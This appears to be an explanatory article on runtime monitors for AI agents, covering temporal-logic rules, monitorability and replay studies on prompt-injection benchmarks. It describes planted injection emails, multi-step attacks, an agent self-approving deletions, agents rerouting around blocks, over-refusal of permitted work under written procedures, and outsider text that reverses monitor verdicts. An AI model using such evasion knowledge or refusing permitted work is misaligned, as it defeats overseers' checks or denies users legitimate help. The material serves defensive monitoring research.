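# Runtime monitors for deployed AI systems: what they check and what they should not reveal

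## How a runtime monitor turns a rule and a trace into a verdict

Runtime monitoring checks a computer system while it runs by comparing what the system does with a written rule. The method comes from conventional software, where engineers may use it to check whether a phone app or a power plant controller behaves as its designers intended. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions such as running a command, sending a message or deleting a file.

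The academic field behind runtime monitoring is runtime verification, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Some researchers reserve "monitoring" for methods that interact with the system and "verification" for passive ones, but the textbook chapter *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that the community has not agreed on the difference between the terms.

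When an AI agent tidies up a company's file server, each observed step, such as a call to the delete command, is an event. The sequence of events so far is a trace. The specification is the formal rule that the trace must satisfy, and the monitor is a program that checks the trace against the specification as the trace grows. The result is the verdict, which is satisfied, violated or undecided. The reaction is the response to a verdict. It can range from a line in a log to shutting the agent down, with alerts, blocked actions, replaced actions and a switch to a different model in between. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, can change the reaction without changing the rule.

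A specification splits all possible traces into those it allows and those it forbids. The boundary is the line between the two, including any number in the rule, such as a time limit. A monitor has to apply the boundary and may disclose it in doing so.

### Testing, proof and monitoring

Before release, a tester runs the system on some chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A proof, also done in advance, is meant to establish more than testing can. In model checking, an algorithm examines every run that a mathematical model of the system permits. In theorem proving, a person, usually with software help, proves the system correct as a mathematician would prove a theorem. A monitor does less than either kind of proof because it checks only whether the current run obeys the rule.

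Checking one run of a system against a rule takes much less computation than checking all its possible runs. Leucker and Schallhart describe the difference using formal languages, where a run is a word and a rule is a set of permitted words. Monitoring tests whether one word belongs to that set, while model checking tests whether the words for all the system's runs belong to it. When the sets are represented as nondeterministic finite automata, as is standard, the first problem is complete for NLOGSPACE, a class of problems solvable in very little memory, and the second is complete for PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be far harder.

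Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* that monitoring is incomplete because it checks only the runs that occur. A year without a violation therefore does not show that other runs would comply. But a monitor needs only the system's events, not a model of the system, so it can check a black box. This is important for language-model agents, whose plans come from a random sampling process that nobody can enumerate. A monitor can also catch failures that proof in advance misses. Leucker, writing in *ERCIM News*, notes that even a verified program may misbehave when it runs, because of a compiler bug or because the real environment differs from the assumed one. Leucker and Schallhart describe leaving the monitor in the finished product as "testing forever".

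### Writing the rule down

Most rules about behaviour concern the order of events, for example that one event must happen before another or must never happen after it. Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for order, and a formula that uses them has a truth value at each event of a trace. Most of what follows needs only three of these operators.

- Always, written □φ: the statement φ holds at this event and at every later one.
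- Eventually, written ◇φ: φ holds at this event or at some later one.
- Once in the past, written ◆φ: φ holds at this event or at some earlier one.

An operator could use these to write □(delete → ◆approve), which requires every deletion to come after some approval. This rule is nearly useless for a file server, because an approval for one file would permit the deletion of any other, and an approval from last year would still count.

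Metric first-order temporal logic fixes both faults. "First-order" means that events carry data and that rules can refer to it using variables, "for all" and "there exists". "Metric" means that each event has a time stamp and each temporal operator can have a time interval. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) gives a monitoring algorithm for a large part of this logic, and the example below follows its construction.

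Here is the rule in words: the agent may delete a file only if someone approved the deletion of that same file within the previous 24 hours. In symbols, with time in hours:

□ ∀f. ( delete(f) → ◆[0,24) approve(f) )

Because the variable f appears on both sides of the arrow, the approval must be for the same file as the event that requires it. The interval restricts when the approval can occur. If τᵢ is the time stamp of event i, the formula ◆[a,b) φ holds at event i exactly when φ holds at some event j, no later than i, with a ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ < b. "Eventually" is defined the same way, except that j is no earlier than i and τⱼ − τᵢ must be in the interval.

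The round bracket after 24 means that an approval exactly 24 hours old does not count. The English sentence did not specify this part of the boundary, and somebody has to choose it before a machine can apply the rule.

### Five events

The obvious way to check a deletion is to search back through the trace for an approval. That would mean keeping the whole trace and rereading part of it at every deletion. The monitor of Basin and colleagues keeps a small table instead. Each row is a pair: a file that someone approved, and the age of the approval. When a new event arrives, the monitor

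1. adds the time since the previous event to every age in the table,
2. drops every pair whose age has reached 24 hours,
3. adds the pair (f, 0) if the new event approves file f, and
4. looks f up in the table if the new event deletes f, and reports a violation if it finds no entry.

Suppose that the server holds three files, `ledger`, `draft` and `map`, and that the monitor starts with an empty table.

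| Event | Hour | What happens | Stored pairs after the event | Result of the check | Verdict on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | approve(ledger) | (ledger, 0) | no deletion | undecided |
| 2 | 6 | approve(draft) | (ledger, 6), (draft, 0) | no deletion | undecided |
| 3 | 20 | delete(ledger) | (ledger, 20), (draft, 14) | ledger found, age 20 | undecided |
| 4 | 26 | approve(map) | (draft, 20), (map, 0) | no deletion; ledger dropped at age 26 | undecided |
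| 5 | 31 | delete(draft) | (map, 5) | draft dropped at age 25; no entry left | violated |

At event 5, the approval for `draft` is 25 hours old, and the table also has a fresh approval, but it is for `map`. Under the crude rule, which ignores data and time, either approval would have been enough to allow the deletion.

The monitor judged event 5 using only the pairs left over from event 4, the five hours that had passed, and the event itself. The operator could have erased events 1 to 4 by then without changing the verdict. The table summarizes the past by keeping only what can still affect the verdict under the rule.

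In row 3, the pair for `ledger` stays in the table after the agent deletes the file, because the rule doesn't limit an approval to one use. If a colleague restored `ledger` at hour 21, the agent could delete it again on the old approval. The monitor applies the formula correctly, but the formula probably omits a restriction the operator intended. To add that restriction, the formula needs the temporal operator "since", which can require that the file has not been deleted since the approval. The monitor would then remove the pair when the deletion occurs.

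Basin and colleagues prove a bound on the table's size for the case in which every event carries finitely many data items and only a limited number of events share a time stamp. However long the monitor has been running, the size of the stored data is at most polynomial in the number of distinct data items seen so far. The deletion rule is a simpler case, because the table never holds a file whose last approval is a day old.

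Time limits can nonetheless make a badly designed monitor need too much memory. In *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic*, Gunadi and Tiu (2013) built monitors into the Android phone system, where apps generate thousands of events an hour with time stamps in milliseconds. One of their policies concerns three calls between apps, each within ten seconds of the one before. An older method, which expands every interval into all its subintervals, would produce about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ formulas for this policy, whose truth values no phone could store. Gunadi and Tiu restricted their language to past-time operators whose intervals start at zero, and showed that the monitor then needs only one time stamp per operator. With the operator "once", for example, if an approval from an hour ago and one from ten hours ago both count now, the newer one will count for longer, so the monitor can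 discard the older. The deletion rule has this form, so the monitor needs to store only one age per file.

### Why four rows are undecided

After event 4, the agent had made one deletion, with a valid approval, and the verdict was still "undecided". Because the specification begins with "always", a verdict of "satisfied" at that point would have been a prediction about later events, and the next event broke the specification.

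Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, make this precise with a three-valued semantics. Given a finite trace,

- the verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace satisfies the rule,
- it is "satisfied" if every continuation does, and
- in all other cases it is "undecided".

Leucker and Schallhart use this to derive two requirements for a good monitor, impartiality and anticipation. Impartiality means that the monitor must not give a final verdict while some continuation of the trace would lead to a different one. Anticipation means that it must give the final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one.

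A later approval cannot undo the violation at event 5, so the verdict is final and, strictly speaking, the monitor's work is done. In practice, operators also want to know about later deletions that break the rule, so the monitor of Basin and colleagues keeps running and reports the position of each offending event and the data that broke the rule, in this case event 5 and `draft`.

For some rules, a monitor can reach the verdict "satisfied". Bauer and colleagues give the example of a rule that nothing bad may happen until a program has called its initialisation function. If the call occurs before anything bad happens, the rule is permanently satisfied and the monitor could switch off. For rules without data or clock times, they also show how to build the monitor automatically as the smallest possible deterministic finite-state machine with three outputs. When they applied this method to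 a published collection of typical specifications, almost all the resulting machines had fewer than 100 states and transitions.

### Rules that no monitor can settle

A safety property is a rule whose every violation can be detected from a finite trace. The deletion rule is a safety property because any violation happens at a particular deletion, and the trace up to that point is enough to prove it. Any formula of the form "always φ" is a safety property if φ refers only a limited distance into the future. A co-safety property is a rule whose every satisfaction can be detected from a finite trace. For example, "the agent eventually makes a backup" is satisfied as soon as the first backup appears in the trace, though no finite trace can refute it.

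Monitorability is a weaker condition than safety or co-safety. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018) calls a property monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation after which the verdict is final. All safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, and so are combinations of them with "and", "or" and "not", which is why Bauer and colleagues call it a mistake to think that monitors suit only safety properties.

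Monitorability guarantees only that a final verdict always stays possible, so a monitor can still miss violations. For example, two rules from above can be joined to require that an agent never delete a file without a fresh approval and that it eventually make a backup. The joint rule is monitorable because an unapproved deletion could always come next and would prove a violation. Yet an agent that deletes nothing and never makes a backup also violates the rule, and the monitor stays at "undecided" forever. *Gray-Box Monitoring of Hyperproperties with an Application to Privacy* (2021) refines the classic notion of monitorability by also considering whether a program can compute the verdict.

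Any help desk might adopt the rule that every request is eventually answered, written □(request → ◇answer). Pinisetty and colleagues give nearly the same rule as their example of one that is not monitorable. After any finite trace, the verdict "violated" would be wrong, because the system might still answer every open request and never receive another. "Satisfied" would also be wrong, because a new request might arrive and never be answered. The only correct verdict is therefore "undecided", however long the monitor runs.

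A deadline repairs the rule. Require an answer to each request r in less than six hours:

□ ∀r. ( request(r) → ◇[0,6) answer(r) )

With a six-hour limit in the rule, a finite trace can show that a request has gone unanswered for too long, so the rule is now a safety property. Monitors of this family require such a limit. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017), for example, describes a monitor that rejects formulas in which an "eventually" has no upper limit.

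The repair has two drawbacks. It changes the rule, since an answer after seven hours satisfied the old version and violates the new one, so the operator should be able to explain why six hours is the right limit. The monitor must also now wait before it can give a verdict. Basin and colleagues work through a similar case, in which every value that enters a variable `in` must appear in a variable `out` less than six time units later. The value 3 enters at time 6. It has not appeared in `out` by the events at times 7 and 9, but it could still appear in time, so the monitor gives no verdict. The next event has time stamp 13, after the window has closed, and only then can the monitor report that the rule failed at time 6. The violation was already certain at time 12, but a monitor that advances only when an event arrives could not detect it until 13. An operator who needs prompt alarms can feed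 the monitor regular clock ticks as events.

### Detection and enforcement

Runtime verification in the narrow sense only produces a verdict. As Leucker and Schallhart describe it, detecting a violation typically does not affect the run. When the `draft` file is lost at event 5, the monitor reports the loss to the operator but does not prevent it.

Enforcement means that the monitor's reaction changes what happens. To enforce a rule here, the monitor has to intercept the agent's request and check the deletion before it is executed. If it refuses event 5, the file survives and the trace stays free of violations. A monitor that prevents or replaces actions in this way is called a shield. Rules about the past suit enforcement well because everything needed for the check is already in the table when the request comes in. A deadline rule is violated when an answer doesn't come in time, so there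 is no action to block. The operator can only arrange for something else to happen shortly before the deadline, such as a warning to a staff member.

Blocking single actions also does less than one would hope to make the whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature form of enforcement, with guarantees that cover single steps or short stretches of a plan. In one study of household agents, monitoring cut unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. In another, of agents that carry out customer transactions, the monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That last result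 comes from a single study, and the review gives seven of the field's nine principal claims its lowest grade of certainty, so the figure may well not survive replication. The mechanism is still plausible, because a rule constrains only the kind of event it covers, while the agent goes on pursuing the task.

Basin and colleagues can prove by logic that their monitor applies its formula correctly, but whether a formula picks out the runs that do harm is an empirical question, and the formula may be poor. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

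Two rates measure how well a monitor separates harmful runs from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful runs on which the monitor fires, and the benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs on which it fires. Neither is informative alone, since a monitor that fires on every run has a perfect detection rate. A verdict that is correct under the rule can still worsen either rate. On the file server, the monitor does not fire when a clerk approves the destruction of evidence and has the agent delete it within the hour, which lowers the detection rate. It does fire when an employee clears out old holiday photos on a two-day-old approval, which raises the benign firing rate.

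The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common harm is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 10,000 runs are harmful, the detection rate is 90 per cent and the benign firing rate is 2 per cent. The monitor fires on 90 harmful runs and 198 harmless ones, so more than two in three alarms are false. If the operator extends the time limit from 24 hours to 48, some false alarms will disappear, and perhaps some true ones too. Operators tune the numbers in a rule to manage this trade-off, and those numbers are often the part of the boundary they are least willing to publish.

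### Who can learn the boundary

An observer is anyone who may learn something about the boundary: the monitored model, a user, the operator, an auditor or the public. Publishing the rule is the most obvious way to reveal the boundary, but running the monitor can reveal it too. Monitors can also disclose information to each other. Sánchez and colleagues describe systems spread over several organisations, in which monitors must exchange partial observations to reach a verdict and may breach confidentiality by doing so. Hiding or blurring the event data to prevent this limits the verdicts the monitors can give.

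The table lists the main channels for a system like the file server. The last column shows who usually sees each one, though this depends on how the operator has set up the system.

| Channel | What it discloses about the boundary | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification text | All of it, the 24-hour limit included | The operator and auditors; the monitored model if the text is in its instructions; everyone if the operator publishes it |
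| Verdicts | On which side of the boundary one particular trace lies | The operator and auditors; users and the model only if the system passes verdicts on |
| Reactions | The same as a verdict, wherever the reaction is noticeable | The model and the user in the case of a refused deletion; only the operator in the case of a silent log entry |
| Explanations | The part of the rule that decided the case, such as the age of an approval | Whoever receives the refusal, often both the user and the model |
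| Logs | Many verdicts, with the data and times behind them | The operator and auditors |
| Timing | A time limit, where the moment of the reaction depends on one: an alarm six hours after a request suggests a six-hour deadline | Anyone who notices the reaction and knows when the request was made |

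## Temporal rules tested on recorded runs of AI agents

The deletion rule worked on five invented events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well rules of this kind pick out the harmful runs of real AI agents, using recordings from three public benchmarks rather than new runs. The researchers turned each recorded run into a trace of events, checked the traces against rules in metric first-order temporal logic, and compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' own labels. They checked the traces with an unmodified copy of MonPoly, the monitor that Basin and colleagues built for this logic.

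### Three collections of recorded runs

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants an instruction in text the agent reads while working, such as an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow it. Its four suites of tasks cover banking, the chat service Slack, travel booking, and a workspace with email and a calendar. Each recording contains the agent's tool calls and separate labels for whether the attacker's task and the user's task succeeded. Kekatos and colleagues mainly studied 6,899 of the about 36,700 recordings, those in which the model GPT-4o worked without any defence. They dropped 96 that had no usable tool calls, which left 6,680 attacked runs and 123 benign ones. The attack succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs.

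STAC contains 483 multi-turn attacks. Each is a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually, followed by a last step that does the harm. STAC has no benign runs, so it can be used to measure a rule's detection rate but not how often the rule fires on benign runs.

R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work in domains including smart homes, traffic control and phones. Its labels mark 301 records as unsafe and 270 as safe.

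### From tool calls to events

AgentDojo alone has 68 different tools, and other benchmarks use other names, so a reusable rule cannot refer to tools by name. Kekatos and colleagues therefore reduce tool calls to a few types of event. Five of the types are risky actions:

- destroying something, for example by deleting, cancelling or purging it
- removing a protection, for example by disabling or unlocking it
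- committing money, for example by paying or transferring
- sending data out, for example by emailing, sharing or uploading
- operating or reconfiguring a device or system

A further type is approval. A script assigns the types by looking for words in the tool's name, so that a tool with "delete" in its name is destructive and one with "confirm" in its name is an approval. Calls that match no type, such as most calls that only read data, produce no event. There is one rule for each risky type, and all five have the same form. The rule for destructive actions is

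□ ∀a. ( destructive(a) → ◆approved(a) )

The conversion discards the arguments of each call, so the rule cannot tie an approval to the specific action approved, though it appears to. On STAC, the variable a stands for the whole chain, so an approval of anything covers every later risky action in the same chain. Kekatos and colleagues deliberately set no time limit, so that no alarm could come from too tight a window.

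STAC's chain 395 has four calls, `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The monitor ignores the first two and treats `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval and `delete` as a destructive action. Because the approval comes before the deletion, the monitor reports nothing, although every chain in STAC is an attack. The agent made the `confirm_for_deletion` call itself, and the call's name does not show whether a human approved the deletion. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a paper on connecting different monitors to one agent, Ferrando (2026) warns that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval.

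Matching on names also caused a simpler mistake. The list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched "slack". As a result, 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` counted as approvals and suppressed every later alarm in their runs. Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar fault affecting read-only tools, which raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent and lowered benign firing from 31.7 to 29.3 per cent. They report the corrections, but they settled the final word list after seeing a first set of results. They also assigned types to 54 tool names by hand, and the script's types matched theirs for 47. Across the four ways of assigning types that they tried, detection on AgentDojo ranges from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent and benign firing from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent.

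The logical part of the pipeline is much more reliable. On STAC, three monitors flag exactly the same chains: MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked correctness proof, and DejaVu, an independent monitor that uses a different algorithm. But all three read the same event log, so their agreement cannot reveal whether the script assigned a call the wrong type. According to the paper's abstract, all three benchmarks were run through MonPoly, but the description of the method mentions MonPoly runs only for STAC and some handwritten logs. The verdicts on AgentDojo and R-Judge probably come from a checker that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves.

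### What the five rules flagged

On STAC, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8 per cent). Most of the other 136 chains end in an action outside the five risky types, such as a change to a calendar or a spam filter. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 per cent) and 36 of the 123 benign runs (29.3 per cent). Because there are so few benign runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the benign rate is wide, from 22.0 to 37.8 per cent. Across the 22 undefended model configurations in AgentDojo's recordings, the rules flagged 48.4 to 91.7 per cent of successful attacks and 16.7 to 34.8 per cent of benign runs, so GPT-4o's results are not unusual.

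The averages hide large differences between the suites.

| AgentDojo suite (GPT-4o) | Benign runs flagged | Successful attacks flagged | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 79.2% | 97.4% | 40.1% |
| Workspace | 21.7% | 62.9% | 19.9% |
| Slack | 15.4% | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Travel | 11.1% | 16.5% | 9.3% |
| All four | 29.3% | 70.1% | 28.9% |

The rules fire on 19 of 24 benign banking runs because moving money is part of a banking assistant's normal work. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the rules therefore can't be used to block actions, and suggest using them to select runs for human review.

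An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes no later than the harmful call. A rule fired before that call in 1,012 of the successful AgentDojo attacks (52.4 per cent), with a median lead of one tool call. In another 342 (17.7 per cent), the alarm came only at the harmful call, which is still early enough for a shield that checks each call before it runs. The remaining 577 attacks (29.9 per cent) raised no alarm.

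The rules fire on types of action, so an early alarm may not be a response to the attack. An alarm two calls before a theft, for example, may have come from an ordinary email that the user had asked for. A shield acting on that alarm would have stopped the attack by accident and also stopped the user's task. On STAC, where each step before the last is designed to look harmless, an alarm came before the last step in only 57 chains (11.8 per cent) and at the last step or later in 297 (61.5 per cent).

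The rules did badly on R-Judge, flagging 71 of 301 unsafe records (23.6 per cent) and 44 of 270 safe ones (16.3 per cent). Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records are unsafe because of what the agent wrote, such as private information, misinformation or bad advice, which does not show up in the sequence of tool calls. They conclude that R-Judge shows the limit of what this kind of monitoring can detect.

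That conclusion looks too strong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that also checks temporal rules by a fixed procedure, without using a language model for the checking. On R-Judge, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct) was 91.8 per cent, against about 89 per cent for R-Judge's human baseline. The five generic rules score about 34 per cent by the same measure.

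The difference arises partly because ContrAgent's rules can match patterns in the text the model reads and writes, as well as in its tool calls, and partly because Xiao and colleagues derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risk types. Their score therefore measures how rules perform on the kinds of harm they were written for, and operators should expect worse results on unfamiliar kinds.

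### Why the history made no difference

The point of temporal logic is that a verdict can depend on earlier events. On AgentDojo it never did. None of the 6,899 runs contains an approval, so the condition ◆approved(a) is false at every event, and the rule for destructive actions shrinks to

□ ∀a. ¬destructive(a)

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden words would have produced the same verdicts. The other two collections are hardly better, because approvals appear in only 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records.

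Better logging would not have helped on AgentDojo, because each run has exactly one user message, which states the task. The user therefore has no chance to approve an action that the agent proposes later. "Violated" is the correct verdict under the rule, since nobody approved the payment, but the rule requires an approval that the benchmark's setup makes impossible.

In STAC, the user gets 2.61 turns on average. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages for permission instead of relying on tool names, the number of chains with an approval rose from 6 to 39 on a strict reading. The permission came before the harmful step, where it could have changed the verdict, in only 3 of the 483 chains.

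To find out whether approvals are simply rare in recordings of agents, Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a collection of 1,980 recorded customer-service conversations. The agents are told to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. The conversations average 7.08 user turns, and in 1,039 conversations (52.5 per cent) the user gives explicit permission before the change. On recordings like these, the five rules would separate approved actions from unapproved ones. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate. They argue that the field most needs a collection with τ-bench's conversations and AgentDojo's attacks.

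Time limits also could not be tested on the recordings, which preserve the order of events but no clock times. Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules on short logs that they wrote themselves. One rule permits an export of data only if consent is less than 24 hours old. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly passes an export at hour 12 and reports a violation for an export at hour 48. After new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passes. This shows that the verdict on the same action can depend on elapsed time alone, but not how often such a rule would catch an attack. The English rule and the formula differ at the boundary because the formula uses the closed interval [0,24], which also accepts consent exactly 24 hours old.

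### A payment rule that depends on the past

In two AgentDojo banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the legitimate run, the inbox holds a supplier's invoice, and the money goes to the supplier's account, which the lookup shows the user has dealt with before. In the attacked run, the inbox holds a planted request to "pay the March difference", and the money goes to an account number that appears only in that email. Checking the last call alone cannot separate the two runs, because they differ in where the account number came from.

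Kekatos and colleagues turn this into a rule:

□ ∀p. ( transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p) )

The event known_payee(p) occurs when account p appears in a sender or recipient field of the account data, not in running text. The rule has the same form as the deletion rule, but with an account in place of a file and no time limit. The monitor needs only a growing table of known accounts.

| Rule (GPT-4o, banking suite) | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
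|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 456 of 576 (79.2%) | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 403 of 576 (70.0%) | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |

(Each row concerns a single rule. That 79.2 per cent is also the rate at which the five rules together fire on benign banking runs is a coincidence.)

The payee rule misses 53 attacks that the cruder rule catches, presumably because the money in those runs went to an account that already appeared in a sender or recipient field. But it raises alarms on five fewer of the 25 benign runs. The ratio of detection rate to benign firing rate improves from 1.80 to 2.92.

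The payee rule is a real improvement, but it still raises far too many false alarms for automatic blocking. In the same invented population of 10,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful, the cruder rule would fire on 79 harmful runs and 4,356 harmless ones, and the payee rule on 70 and 2,376. About 97 per cent of the payee rule's alarms would be false.

Since 25 benign runs are too few to support firm conclusions, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 benign banking runs from all the models. The payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none, for which they report a p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²³. The p-value is less impressive than it looks because the payee rule can fire only where the cruder rule fires. It could not have added an alarm, so a test of whether removals outnumber additions had only one possible outcome. The drop in the benign firing rate is more informative. It was just under 11 percentage points,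 about half the drop for GPT-4o alone.

A matching rule for the workspace suite flags an email only if no directory or calendar entry had already listed the recipient. It reduced the number of benign runs flagged from 7 to 5 of 46, but also lowered detection from 42.5 to 39.2 per cent. When Kekatos and colleagues put both refined rules back into the full set of five and pooled all four suites, the share of benign runs flagged fell only from 29.0 to 24.2 per cent, because many of these runs also set off one of the other rules.

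ContrAgent's provenance rule does much better on the same benchmark. It blocks a call with side effects if the call's target came from a tool's output, was not named by the user, and is not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. Replayed over AgentDojo's recordings from 22 models, the rule cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent. But Xiao and colleagues took the list partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task. Much of the advantage over the payee rule may come from these reference solutions, which an operator would not have for a user's new task.

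### When outsiders can write into the history

A rule about past events is reliable only if the trace records those events accurately, but outsiders can write some of the text that enters a trace. Kekatos and colleagues tested the effect of such text and found that it reversed the verdict on 94 per cent of the flagged banking runs and 99 per cent of the flagged email runs. The agent's behaviour stayed the same in this test, and only the monitor's table of known payees or contacts was wrong.

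To fix this, they changed the monitor to add an account to the table only if the account arrived in the response to a lookup that the agent had actually issued. The monitor now ignores data that merely has the format of such a response. With this change, the test texts no longer reversed any verdicts. Accuracy stayed the same, with the payee rule still flagging 403 of 576 successful attacks and 6 of 25 benign runs. The result covers only the kind of attack they tested and assumes that the lookup tools themselves are sound.

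When the record was not attacked, the two versions of the payee rule gave identical verdicts on every run. An operator who measured only detection and false alarms on ordinary recordings would have had no reason to prefer the safer version.

The binding also reduces the need for secrecy. Operators have a motive to hide the original specification, because an outsider can use knowledge of what the monitor accepts as a known payee. The bound version depends instead on who can answer the agent's lookups. Reading the rule does not give anyone that ability, so in principle an operator could publish it. Kekatos and colleagues did not test this, because they reused the same texts and did not design a new attack against the bound version.

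None of the recordings has the data to test three further proposed conditions: a trusted contact must predate the current session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a payment to a new payee needs explicit confirmation.

### Twelve fields that a rule may need

Kekatos and colleagues use these gaps to derive twelve fields that each recorded event should have. Together the fields amount to an observability requirement, which specifies the information a monitor must have access to before it can apply a given rule.

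| Fields | What a monitor can check with them |
|---|---|
| tool, action, object | What the agent did, and to which file, record or device |
| actor, recipient, source | Who acted, who receives the money or data, and where a value came from |
| timestamp, session_id | Time limits, and whether something dates from before the current session |
| approval_id | Which approval belongs to which action |
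| state_before, state_after | What the action changed in the system |
| trust_domain | Whether a value came from a trusted tool or from outside text |

The recordings include the tool and the action. A recipient is available in 38.8 per cent of AgentDojo's runs, 58.4 per cent of STAC's chains and 5.8 per cent of R-Judge's records, and an object in roughly a third to a half. None of the three datasets has clock times, session identifiers, system states or trust domains. The software that runs an agent has all twelve values at each tool call, so recording them would take little extra work, but the trace would also hold much more private data.

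The deletion rule from the file server needs four of these fields: the action, the object, the approval and the time stamp. The monitor needs the time stamp to distinguish the expired approval for `draft` from a current one, and the object to avoid applying the approval for `map` to `draft`.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, state the general point as a proposition. They call a policy checkable if a machine can determine from the record whether a run complied with it. The result of a check can be comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. If a field that the policy requires is missing from the record of every step that could bear on the policy, including any approval steps, the result is undecidable. This follows because a decision requires each field to appear in the record of at least one of those steps.

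Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and most of it does follow from what "requires" means. In practice, logging more events does not help if every entry lacks the same field, and later analysis cannot restore a field that left no trace in the record. Their position paper reports measurements from tools the group built itself, but the proposition does not depend on those measurements.

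An "undecided" verdict may become final when more events arrive, but "undecidable" in this sense means that the log has no field for the needed information, so more events won't help. A monitor such as MonPoly doesn't report undecidability. It evaluates the log as it stands, so it reports a violation when the log has no approval, whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. An alarm is therefore proof of an unapproved action only if an approval would have appeared in the log.

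According to Ferrando, a monitor's view is sufficient for a rule exactly when traces that look the same to the monitor always require the same answer. If two such traces require different answers, no monitor with that view can be right about both.

He built a small example in which an agent may send a report about an incident only after approval for that same incident. With the full view, the monitors handled all eight test requests correctly. When he erased the incident identifier, an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as an approval and a report that were both for A, and one of six unsafe reports went out. When he hid the approval events, the monitor blocked both safe reports. He constructed these cases by hand, so they don't measure how often such errors occur, but they show that an incomplete view can cause a monitor to allow unsafe actions or block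 safe ones.

If a trusted component has already checked an approval, Ferrando's monitor can test the same condition using only a true-or-false value and does not need the credential behind the approval.

### What replay cannot show

In a replay the trace is fixed, and the agent never sees the verdict. The figures from Kekatos and colleagues therefore show how many runs trigger a rule, but not how many attacks a shield would stop or how many tasks it would spoil. After a block, an agent might ask the user, give up, or try another equally unsafe route, as agents did in one of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. Xiao and colleagues note that their replays are exact only up to the first block, after which they count the attack as stopped and the task as failed.

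They also ran a live test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, a benchmark that covers seven kinds of customer service. Without any rules, the agent completed 91 per cent of the tasks that the written procedure allowed, but the forbidden action was prevented in only 32 per cent of the tasks that the procedure ruled out.

With ContrAgent blocking calls, the two figures were 90 and 98 per cent. A blocked agent receives a message that names the rule, explains it briefly and may suggest the next step. Recordings of unmonitored agents cannot show how an agent responds to this message. In the healthcare domain, success on permitted tasks fell from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent did not try again after receiving it, although it was allowed to.

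The test also compared two ways of telling an agent about its rules. When Xiao and colleagues put the whole procedure into the agent's instructions and used no monitor, safety reached 94 per cent, but success on permitted tasks dropped to 64 per cent because the agent refused permitted work. Disclosing one rule at a time, at the moment of a violation, reduced success on permitted tasks far less. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45 per cent under written instructions but stayed at 98 per cent under ContrAgent. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which made the software that ContrAgent grew out of, and they compiled its rules from the benchmark's procedures, so an independent replication would be welcome.

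MonPoly has also run inside live agent systems. In *Maris*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) use it to enforce privacy rules among cooperating agents. They avoid missing fields by allowing agents to send each other only messages with predefined, typed fields. They report that attack success fell to zero, with an average delay of 4.87 per cent and little loss of task success. According to Kekatos and colleagues, that evaluation covered three purpose-built applications with 20 synthetic queries each. Other systems, such as Agent-C, intervene even earlier, checking temporal rules while the model is still generating its next call.

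Replay also cannot show how disclosing the rules would affect detection. The five rules did not exist when AgentDojo's runs were recorded, so the agents had never seen them and the people who wrote the attacks were not trying to get past them. The detection rate of 70.1 per cent is therefore the rate for rules that were in effect hidden. Measuring that effect would require a live test in which the agent, the user or an attacker could read the rules.

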